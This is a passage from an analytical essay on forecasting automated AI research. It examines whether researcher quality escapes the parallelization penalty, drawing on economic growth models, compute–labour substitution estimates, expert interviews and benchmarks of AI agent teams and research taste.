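Taste may also go out of date. On one view, it consists largely of rules of thumb that researchers learn from seeing how experiments turn out. As a field moves on, new experiments look less like the ones they learned from, so the rules become less reliable. An AI can read every textbook and interview every expert, but it gains from this only once, and what it learns will become outdated.

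Even a slow loss of taste could matter. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by 1.19. If 10% of taste became obsolete over the same period (an invented figure), the gain would fall to a factor of 1.07, and m would drop from 0.25 to about 0.10. The estimate may already include such a loss, depending on the measures behind it. A fixed test wouldn't show the loss, because its questions stay the same while the research frontier moves.

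Another reader raised a possible error in the opposite direction. AI coding tools let researchers run more experiments, which should teach them good judgement sooner. In the model, AI taste depends only on effective compute, so there is no separate variable for the loss from a moving frontier or the gain from extra practice. If both matter, more coding labour would help improve taste, and it would be harder to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of quality.

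The forecasts also depend on levels of taste that nobody has observed. The model defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. If the best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, such an AI would be about 9.3 above it, and its taste would be 3.7³, or about 51 times the median. The reader who questioned the averaging rule said he had no idea whether a researcher that far above the median would find ideas 50 times better.

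The authors replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so its growth eventually slows, and that the exponential curve is a good approximation around the human range. That answers the worry about unlimited growth, but leaves open how well the curve holds just above the best human, where its accuracy matters most for the forecasts. The survey questions were only about people, so the results can't settle this either.

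### A simpler model without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* shows which conclusions depend on the multiplier for research judgement. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, built the model in February 2026. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He considers early research taste continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he leaves out later, superhuman taste.

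Its main equation is

pace of software progress = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, each person's labour is ten times as effective. This is Amdahl's law, with the tasks AI can't do in place of the sequential steps. The exponent α (alpha) describes diminishing returns to labour, and ζ (zeta) does the same for computing power. In Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so ten times the effective labour makes research 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast.

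More capable AI helps in this model only by raising f. Once AI can do a task, doing it better adds nothing, because Kwa assumes that automated tasks never hold up the rest.

This makes a large difference near full automation. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, a 17-fold increase in effective compute from better software cuts the share of work left to people by a factor of about 2.7, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.2. In Lifland's median case, the same increase in effective compute doubles AI taste, which doubles the pace of research.

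Kwa's median forecast is still that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research in 2032. Most of his simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, helped by rapid growth in computing power. A model can therefore forecast very powerful AI in the 2030s without including taste. But METR's model can't produce accelerating growth unless its inputs accelerate too, and Kwa uses it to forecast when automation arrives, not how fast AI improves afterwards. He acknowledges that progress after automation could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

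## Scarce computing power and the ceiling on parallel work

With a constant λ, adding researchers always speeds up research, however many there already are. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make research about 4,000 times as fast, which would fit a year's progress into just over two hours. Real laboratories would probably hit a limit long before that, because they have only so much computing power for experiments and researchers can usefully do only so much work in parallel.

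Greater ability may avoid these limits, depending on what a better researcher is better at. A researcher who codes and analyses results faster supplies more labour, while one who designs better experiments gets more from the same computing power. When computing power is scarce, a laboratory can't simply substitute one gain for the other, so a single figure for solo output is no longer enough to describe a researcher. Most of the examples below therefore treat the two gains separately.

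### Can labour replace computing power?

Running more copies of an AI researcher doesn't create more computing power for experiments. If 100 copies share a fixed supply and the laboratory adds 900 more, each copy gets a tenth as much. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with the equation

pace of software progress = constant × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β)

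Here K is computing power for research, L is labour, and F combines them into total research effort. If both inputs double, so does F. The exponent λ applies to F, so it discounts extra experiments as well as extra researchers.

The key number in F is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it per researcher. When σ is above 1, computing power and labour are substitutes, and researchers can replace some experiments by choosing and designing the others more carefully. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements. If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, and adding researchers without it adds no output.

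Suppose AI can do all the research, better software lets the laboratory run proportionally more copies of it, and computing power stays fixed. Whether progress becomes explosive then depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for explosive software progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in F is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is less than zero |

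A negative β means ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed human workforce.

λ doesn't appear in the last row. So if labour and computing power are complements, exempting researcher quality from the penalty can't produce an explosion as long as quality only adds labour. However productive the researchers become, they will be waiting for experiments.

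### Two estimates that conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using 27 annual observations from between 2014 and 2024, they examined how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as the relative price of the two changed. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

But research on larger models needs larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean the inputs are perfect complements.

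The estimates conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew so quickly. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as its price fell, as they would if it could replace labour. But if the relevant input is full-size experiments, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour.

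We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes over time could make them badly wrong, especially the second estimate.

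The assumption also means that the second calculation partly uses training computing power to predict training computing power. This helps explain why that calculation accounts for 98% of the variation, so its close fit is a poor reason to prefer it.

Both estimates also change with the method. With data from 2020 onward, they are 1.49 and −0.77. When the price of computing is calculated differently, the first falls below the threshold of 1, to 0.89, although the standard error is too large to distinguish it from 1. Whitfill and Wu, with colleagues, later called the findings inconclusive.

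### More labour or better experiments

If σ is uncertain, the value of each kind of ability is uncertain too. Suppose AI has already raised a laboratory's labour to 100 times today's level, while computing power for experiments is unchanged. The table shows how much a further tenfold gain would speed up research, with λ at 0.6 and equal weights on labour and computing power.

| Further gain | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
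|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour, from more copies or more productive ones | 3.8 times | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Computing power goes ten times as far | 1.2 times | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Both | 4.0 times | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |

The middle column matches the central assumptions of Davidson and Houlden. The other two columns show opposite rankings. If labour can easily replace experiments, researchers who get through more work are worth far more than those who economize on computing power. If labour can't replace experiments at all, only the ability to economize on computing power helps.

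The table applies λ to every gain, as Whitfill and Wu do. That is reasonable if better researchers use the computing power they save to run more experiments at once. If they instead make each experiment ten times as valuable, there is no extra duplication, and the 4.0 in the last column should be 10.

Whitfill and Wu's second version has a natural place for this kind of ability. They define the number of useful experiments as

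x × (research computing power / training computing power)

where x is how much researchers gain by learning from smaller experiments. If research gets as much computing power as training, a laboratory can run one full-size experiment. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, it can run a thousand, and x is 1,000.

They keep x fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers are no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If x is fixed, it doesn't affect whether progress explodes. But a more able researcher seems likely to extrapolate better.

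Suppose experiments are the only bottleneck, λ is 0.6, β is 0.3, and x rises as software improves. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of software lets researchers learn the same amount from experiments with at least 29% less computing power. If λ doesn't apply to this gain, a 19% saving is enough. So even with perfect complements, ability could sustain acceleration with β unchanged, provided the savings continue.

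They may not continue for long, because even the most skilled researcher cannot learn how a large model behaves from an experiment too small to show it.

### What better experiment design might save

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports rough guesses about these savings from March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees considered a scenario like Davidson and Houlden's, with 30 AI copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. In this version, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

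Most of the five said the main constraint was the time and computing power that experiments need. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue. The table gives their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress and of how much faster experiments would go with each improvement.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | No bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
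| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% faster | 5% faster | 30% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Some gain, but less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | A massive gain | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 5% faster |

The answers on how much experiment design could improve fall into two groups, one at 10–15% and the other at two to five times. If experiments are the only bottleneck and λ is 0.6, research would speed up by between 6% and a factor of 2.6. Without the penalty, it would speed up by between 10% and a factor of five. The disagreement about how much experiments could improve therefore matters more than whether λ applies to that improvement.

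A plausible argument supports the low estimates. One researcher said that many people are already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. The researcher also thought that past experiments give limited guidance about what to try next.

By contrast, another researcher suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If the best tenth produce half of all progress, for example, a laboratory that could identify them in advance would get half the progress from a tenth of the computing power, or five times as much progress per unit. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone could recognize those experiments before running them.

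The interviewees also differed on how far small experiments can replace large ones. Laboratories already run many small experiments, and the time needed to write code often limits how many they can run, so more labour would help. But one researcher warned that training with human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on GPT-2 could wrongly discard it.

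These interviews are better evidence about extra thinking than about greater ability, because the imagined copies had the same skills as the people they replaced and could improve a design only by spending more time on it. More able researchers might save more, but nobody estimated how much. The interviews also covered only five people, recruited through professional contacts, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid AI progress.

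### Computing power also runs the researchers

AI researchers need computing power to run, in addition to what their experiments use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their total labour as the computing power that runs them multiplied by a quality term. The available estimates imply that raising quality by one point on the ECI, the capability index, is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies.

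In that model, the gain to research as a whole is smaller because it depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. If that share is 20%, a one-point gain raises total research effort by about 3–6%, well below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Even on the most favourable estimate, the share would have to be about half to reach 15%. The rough calculation of actual returns, based on how much AI speeds up engineers, gives about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

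No company publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers, but that share may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The formula also treats greater ability only as extra AI labour. If more able AI makes experiments more informative too, the same one-point gain is worth more, and the required share of spending falls.

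Scarce computing power can also limit the gain from AI learning to do more kinds of work. Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments is a further constraint. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough computing power to do the work of 900 more. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, the laboratory can use all its people and computing power, giving it the capacity of 1,000 researchers. Capacity stays at 1,000 if AI then learns to do 99% of the tasks, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

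Tadepalli therefore concludes that a lasting acceleration requires AI both to get more work out of each unit of computing power and to learn new tasks. Both improve fast enough in 49% of the simulations, and the first improves more slowly than the second in 80%. Getting more work out of computing power includes doing known tasks better, so this result isn't evidence that better researchers matter less than ones that need less computing power.

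### A ceiling on useful effort

Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let a laboratory do everything at once. Trammell proposes that research has a ceiling, which depends on the tools available for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology". In the proposed model,

useful research effort = the smaller of raw research effort and the effort that parallelization technology can absorb

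If a laboratory has 10,000 AI researchers but can use only 1,000 at a time, the other 9,000 add nothing. Technology can raise this ceiling on parallel work. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let many AI agents work together on a project. An accurate simulator might raise the ceiling for a factory by letting engineers test many changes at once.

Past data might not reveal a ceiling on parallel work. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers has been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than the tools for organizing them.

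What follows depends on how quickly those tools improve:

1. If they improve at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecasts hold.
2. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but more gradually.
3. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

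Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ and β are both 0.6 and each doubling of software brings 1.5 doublings of research effort. If the ceiling rises as fast as research effort, growth becomes 23% faster with each doubling of software. If the ceiling doubles only 1.25 times, growth becomes 11% faster, and if it doubles just once, growth doesn't speed up.

Trammell's argument makes a high r weaker evidence for an explosion. If AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown, automated research on fixed inputs could explode in this model, but that is no longer guaranteed, because it also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If software has improved more slowly, there still won't be an explosion.

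### Does the ceiling apply to ability?

Trammell lists more intelligent copies and more numerous copies as separate ways for AI to speed up research. This suggests that greater ability would help even when a laboratory can't use any more researchers, though that depends on how ability enters the equation.

If ability counts as extra raw effort, the ceiling applies to it just as it does to headcount. A laboratory that can use the work of only 1,000 average researchers would then gain nothing if its 1,000 researchers became ten times as productive. Trammell's formula gives this result whenever a forecaster enters ability as headcount equivalents.

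If ability makes the useful work more valuable, it multiplies whatever progress the ceiling allows. In the example where growth doesn't speed up, suppose each doubling of software also makes every researcher's results 10% more valuable. Growth then becomes 10% faster with each doubling, even though the ceiling rises no faster than before.

The better description depends on what sets the ceiling. If researchers have to wait for experiments, thinking faster can speed up their work only so much. Suppose a laboratory trains a model for 30 days, then takes 60 days to study the results and plan the next one. It completes about four cycles a year. With unlimited thinking speed, it could complete at most about 12, three times as many.

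Better judgement can improve on this in two ways. If each cycle achieves twice as much, the laboratory progresses six times as fast as it did originally. If researchers can also tell after ten days that they have learned all they need from a run, they can stop it early, which triples the number of cycles again. The interviewees mentioned early stopping as one possible gain from abundant AI labour.

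But both gains have limits. A result contains only so much information, and no researcher can use the outcome of an experiment that hasn't happened yet. Trammell points out that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one requires a technological advance such as faster chips.

The minimum length of a cycle matters most for acceleration. If a cycle can't take less than 30 days and each one doubles the level of software, software doubles about 12 times a year. That would be extremely fast, but the growth rate would be constant. Growth would keep accelerating only if each cycle achieved more than the last. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), development cycle length also becomes the limit once research throughput is high, and the growing difficulty of research can later end the acceleration.

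If coordination sets the ceiling instead, more capable researchers may be able to raise it. Trammell says that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, and divide themselves among promising directions. Better researchers might be better at these tasks. Designing better parallelization technology is also a research problem, but that research is subject to the same limits, so ability could raise the ceiling only gradually.

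Trammell also gives an example in which more parallel attempts could never replace judgement. A laboratory cannot find the best AI model by trying every possible one at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions. Storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Someone therefore has to choose which models to try, and a laboratory that has reached its ceiling on parallel work can still improve those choices.

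### When computing power isn't fixed

Most of these calculations hold computing power fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for many years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for links between research in different parts of the economy. Better software can help people design better chips, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Economic growth also pays for more research.

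These links can produce acceleration that no single field could produce alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.4%. A 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither field would accelerate by itself, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate. (The numbers are invented.)

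Davidson and colleagues mainly analyse links between sectors and how much of the work in each is automated, rather than whether one better researcher differs from several average ones. Tadepalli notes that they also model how quickly AI takes over tasks, which corresponds to capability growth in Tadepalli's own model. An AI that learns new tasks therefore has an effect beyond adding copies, but it remains unclear whether λ should apply to an AI that does the same task better.

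In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Over a period that long, AI could relieve a shortage of computing power by helping to produce more. But in the first months after automation, a laboratory would have to rely mainly on researchers who can learn more from the computing power it already has.

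## What tests of AI agents show about numbers and ability

Researchers can give the same task to more copies of an AI model, or to a stronger model, and see how much each helps, a comparison they can't make with human scientists. Most tests so far measure quality by the result that one agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) gets on its own. This is a form of solo output, though a test score is seldom proportional to progress. Only a few tests vary both numbers and ability, and those use small teams.

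### Sharing a fixed budget among more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams worked independently, some reported to a coordinator, some debated with each other, and some did both. Each team split a single agent's token budget, so each member had fewer tokens. The last two columns show how much the success rate changed relative to one agent.

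| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, so the extra agents mostly looked up information the first one already had.

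λ describes a slightly different situation, in which each added researcher works as long as the others. If four agents share one agent's budget, each works a quarter as long, and with a λ of 0.6 they would together make only 57% as much progress as the one agent. But we can't work out λ from these results, because a success rate doesn't measure how far a field has advanced.

Coordination used much of the budget. The number of reasoning turns grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724 for a team of n agents, so doubling a team about tripled the turns. By extrapolation, ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with 7 for one agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning.

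How much extra agents helped also depended on ability. They stopped helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, which is the study's most robust finding. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

Able agents could seem to gain less from working with others even if they never get in each other's way, because a success rate can't go above 100%. A second attempt adds less when the first is already likely to succeed, as with two researchers trying the same project. Any test with a ceiling will tend to show this pattern.

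### Teams on open-ended problems

Tasks where the score can keep improving are closer to research. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four such tasks. Their best score on an optimization contest problem was 21% higher on average. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth task, which was to improve the training of a small language model.

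The contest score probably isn't proportional to progress, since the last few points usually take far more work than the first few. If it were, a 21% higher score from four times as many agents would give a λ of only 0.14.

The parallel agents also slowed down, with their best score on the contest problem rising by just 1.2% over the second half of the budget. A team that communicated finished 13% ahead of the non-communicating agents on one task but slightly behind them on the contest problem. Teams whose agents periodically dropped their old sessions did better, finishing 15% ahead of the parallel agents on one task. Some of the slowdown that looks like agents running out of ideas may therefore come from agents keeping too much of their own history.

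The way a team is organized can make a large difference to its results. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three arrangements of agents for speeding up small programs that run on graphics chips (GPUs). Agents that shared results and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9–27.5% less time than those of agents working independently, and 1.3–33.9% less time than those of agents that shared results but had no roles. Because 33.9% is larger than 27.5%, sharing without roles must have been worse than not sharing in at least one case. This fits the worry about crowding, since agents that see the same early success may all start to copy it.

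More agents help most clearly when the bottleneck is waiting for experiments. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent has its own physical robot and can copy successful recipes from the others. Adding agent–robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a good recipe. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a GPU each and got about eight times as many experiments.

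Running eight times as many experiments doesn't necessarily produce eight times as much progress. On 30 past machine-learning competitions, one AI system placed ahead of 81.5% of entrants on average after a day and 83.1% after three days. Tripling the running time therefore gained 1.6 percentage points, though places near the top are harder to gain.

They also describe a limit set by the agents' ability. In earlier work, agents that could respond only once to a fixed prompt gained nothing significant from a cleverer strategy for searching among solutions. Noisy scoring may partly explain that result, but an agent that can't work through a complicated bug will fail to fix it however good the search strategy is.

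Some figures for the ideal team size measure cost. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Token use affects what a developer pays, but this result doesn't show that eight agents make the fastest progress.

### How well one agent chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct test of ability. It measures research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. This agent is the same for every model, so coding skill doesn't affect the score much. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one GPU.

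Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

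The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two measures can differ this much because late improvements are hard to find, so a small lead in score can take many more hours of computing to gain. The faster rate matters for forecasts that treat taste as progress per experiment. Using it in the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's inputs raises from 51% to 88% the chance that better taste alone makes progress accelerate.

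These tasks are more clearly defined than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The benchmark also assigns the problem, so it can't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

The main limitation for studying the parallelization penalty is that each agent worked alone and ran one experiment at a time. No other researcher could duplicate its work, so the tests cover only the case of a single researcher, where the penalty never reduces the benefit of higher quality.

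Results for a population of agents could differ considerably from results for a single agent. Suppose a problem has eight possible solutions, one of which works. An agent with no judgement tries them in random order and needs 4.5 experiments on average. An agent with good judgement always ranks the right one in its top two and needs 1.5 on average. Working alone, the better agent is three times as fast.

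Now suppose there are eight agents of each kind, each with its own GPU. If the agents without judgement divide up the list, they find the answer in one round, which the better agents can't beat. If the better agents are identical copies that don't coordinate, they all try the same solution first and need a second round half the time. They therefore average 1.5 rounds, which is slower than the agents without judgement.

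The advantage of better taste returns when there are many more options than agents. With 800 possible solutions, eight coordinated agents choosing at random need about 50 rounds. If better taste rules out two thirds of the options, they need about 17, which is again three times as fast. Real research usually has far more options than researchers, which is a reason to count taste in full. But identical copies might still rank those options in the same order.

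Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing faster than the one they measured. They may be right, since a better agent should also be better at learning from other agents' results. But their experiment doesn't test this.

### Do copies of a model have the same ideas?

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and habits, so we might expect them to duplicate each other's work more than people do. A much-cited 2024 count by Si and colleagues supports this. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) reports that only about 5% of the 4,000 AI-generated research ideas in that count were not duplicates.

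That leaves about 200 distinct ideas. Going from one idea to 4,000 therefore gives an average exponent of 0.64, close to the λ that many forecasters use, but the exponent falls steeply along the way. If a model draws at random from 200 equally likely ideas, the first 1,000 draws find 199 of them, and the next 3,000 find the last one. In practice, some ideas are rarer than others, so new ones would keep appearing for longer, but a single λ would still describe the process badly. The count also covers only ideas for projects, and the same idea can lead to different results depending on who carries it out.

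Using different models may not add much variety of ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models to train a small language model, nanoGPT, in fewer steps. The agents had no internet access, yet almost every model found the same winning ideas. Kim and colleagues put the overlap between agents in their teams at 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe overlap in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents do and in another as the similarity of the agents' text, so the figure is only a rough guide.

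It is less clear whether stronger models repeat each other more. In Prime Intellect's test, strong models differed from weak ones mainly in experimenting more carefully. Weak models often dropped a good idea after one noisy result, or took their own crashes as proof that the idea didn't work. Strong models retested borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the method had changed.

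So in this test, greater ability mainly meant succeeding more often with the same ideas. As in the earlier example of researchers attacking one hard problem, that kind of ability loses some of its value when many researchers work in parallel, which is a reason to apply at least part of the parallelization penalty to researcher quality.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that ability can also widen the choice of ideas. They classified 540 submissions by how far each departed from published methods. Most of the least efficient submissions just tuned a known recipe, while the more efficient ones usually combined several known methods. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no more than one in 30 of any model's submissions changed the structure of a method. But unusual ideas aren't necessarily varied, since ten copies of a strong model could all make the same unusual change. Neither study compares the overlap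 among copies of a strong model with the overlap among copies of a weak one.

Trammell's remark that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower than an Einstein and a Bohr suggests mixing different models. Kim and colleagues tried this with 13 mixed teams on web research. Debating teams scored 2 percentage points higher than teams using only the strong model, and teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower. This test fits the remark poorly, though, because many of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weak one, which is more like Einstein working with a student than with Bohr. Trammell expects developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

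Better organization might also reduce duplication. Asaria and colleagues run a population of about ten thousand AI researchers that compete for computing power by submitting proposals, which other AI systems review. One group reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing, although the groups that tested it don't yet agree on the result. The human manager had asked only for better training methods, but the work still converged on one approach, partly because the manager based later requests on earlier papers. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this arrangement with an unorganized crowd with the same computing power.

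### How many weaker attempts match a stronger model?

Repeated sampling, an old way to get more from a weak model, gives the model many attempts and keeps the best. Brown and colleagues studied it in 2024, and METR used it that year to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning tasks. All of METR's agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. Many short attempts can't easily replace one long attempt in which each step builds on the last.

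Prime Intellect's results allow a rough estimate of how many attempts it takes to make up for lower ability. Each agent used eight GPUs and tried to reduce the number of training steps from the 3,290 that its starting method needed.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Best result | Days of work for the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
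| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |

Opus 4.8 did not quite match in three days what Fable 5 did in one. To estimate how many separate one-day attempts Opus 4.8 would need to match Fable 5, we have to know how much its attempts vary. The published figures are for the best of several attempts, usually at least three, so we have to assume how much they vary.

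Suppose that each model's results follow a bell curve, that all the models have the same spread, and that each figure is the best of equally many attempts. Typical attempts by Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 then differ by 170 steps, the same as their best ones. The number of independent attempts that gives the weaker model an even chance of matching a typical attempt by the stronger one is

attempts = ln(0.5) / ln(Φ(gap/spread))

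where the spread is one standard deviation and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its average.

| Assumed spread of a model's attempts | Opus 5 attempts to match one by Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 attempts to match one by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | about 2 | about 15 |
| 50 steps | about 3 | about 2,100 |
| 30 steps | about 5 | about 95 million |

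A spread of 100 is probably close to the maximum. If 3,180 was the best of three attempts, a spread that large would put a typical attempt by Opus 4.8 at about 3,260, barely better than the starting point. So 15 is probably a low estimate, and overlap between attempts would raise the number further.

A few extra attempts can therefore make up for a small gap in ability, but the number needed rises extremely quickly as the gap widens. In the growth equation, the number rises more slowly. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in a day, about 2.5 times as many as the 110 that Opus 4.8 saved. If steps saved measured solo output, a λ of 0.6 would make about five copies of Opus 4.8 equal to one Fable 5. A real team might do better than separate attempts because its members could build on each other's results, so the number of copies needed in a well-organized team may lie between five and the number of separate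 attempts needed.

Other results fit the same pattern. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its efficiency was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5, at 42% higher cost. An earlier project, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), allows a comparison across a larger gap between models. Its agents, running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, used around 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 training runs and reached 2,930 steps. The best attempt by Fable 5 used at most about 1,700 GPU-hours and reached 2,726. Eight times the computing power didn't make up for weaker models, though this is only suggestive because the rules differed and Fable 5 also made other attempts.

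Some steps may be out of reach however many attempts are made. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts. The highest rate of invention that fits zero in 540 at the usual 95% level is 0.56% of submissions. At that rate, about 124 attempts would give an even chance of at least one invention. If the true rate is zero, more attempts won't help. However, the human experts didn't invent anything either, so these tasks may not require invention.

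### Varying numbers and ability together

Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger populations of agents. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools can delay that. Trammell suggests using the problem of training nanoGPT more efficiently, which has a long record of human progress to compare with the agents' results. METR (2026) counts 77 records set by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

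To test whether the penalty applies to ability, the experiment would also have to include both a weaker and a stronger model at every population size. Results for one model across population sizes would give λ. The change in the stronger model's advantage as the population grows would give θ, the exponent on quality.

Suppose the stronger model is four times as fast when one copy works alone, and λ is 0.6.

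| Advantage of the stronger model in large populations | Exponent on quality (θ) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.5 | Abler agents also work together better |
| 4 times | 1 | The penalty doesn't apply to ability |
| 2.3 times | 0.6 | The penalty applies to ability in full |
| 1.5 times | 0.3 | Abler agents crowd onto the same ideas |

Measuring the time each population takes to reach a fixed target would be better than measuring how far it gets in a fixed time. A stronger population gets further in the same time and so runs into harder problems, which would make its advantage look smaller than it is. With a fixed target, every population makes the same amount of progress, so β affects them all about equally.

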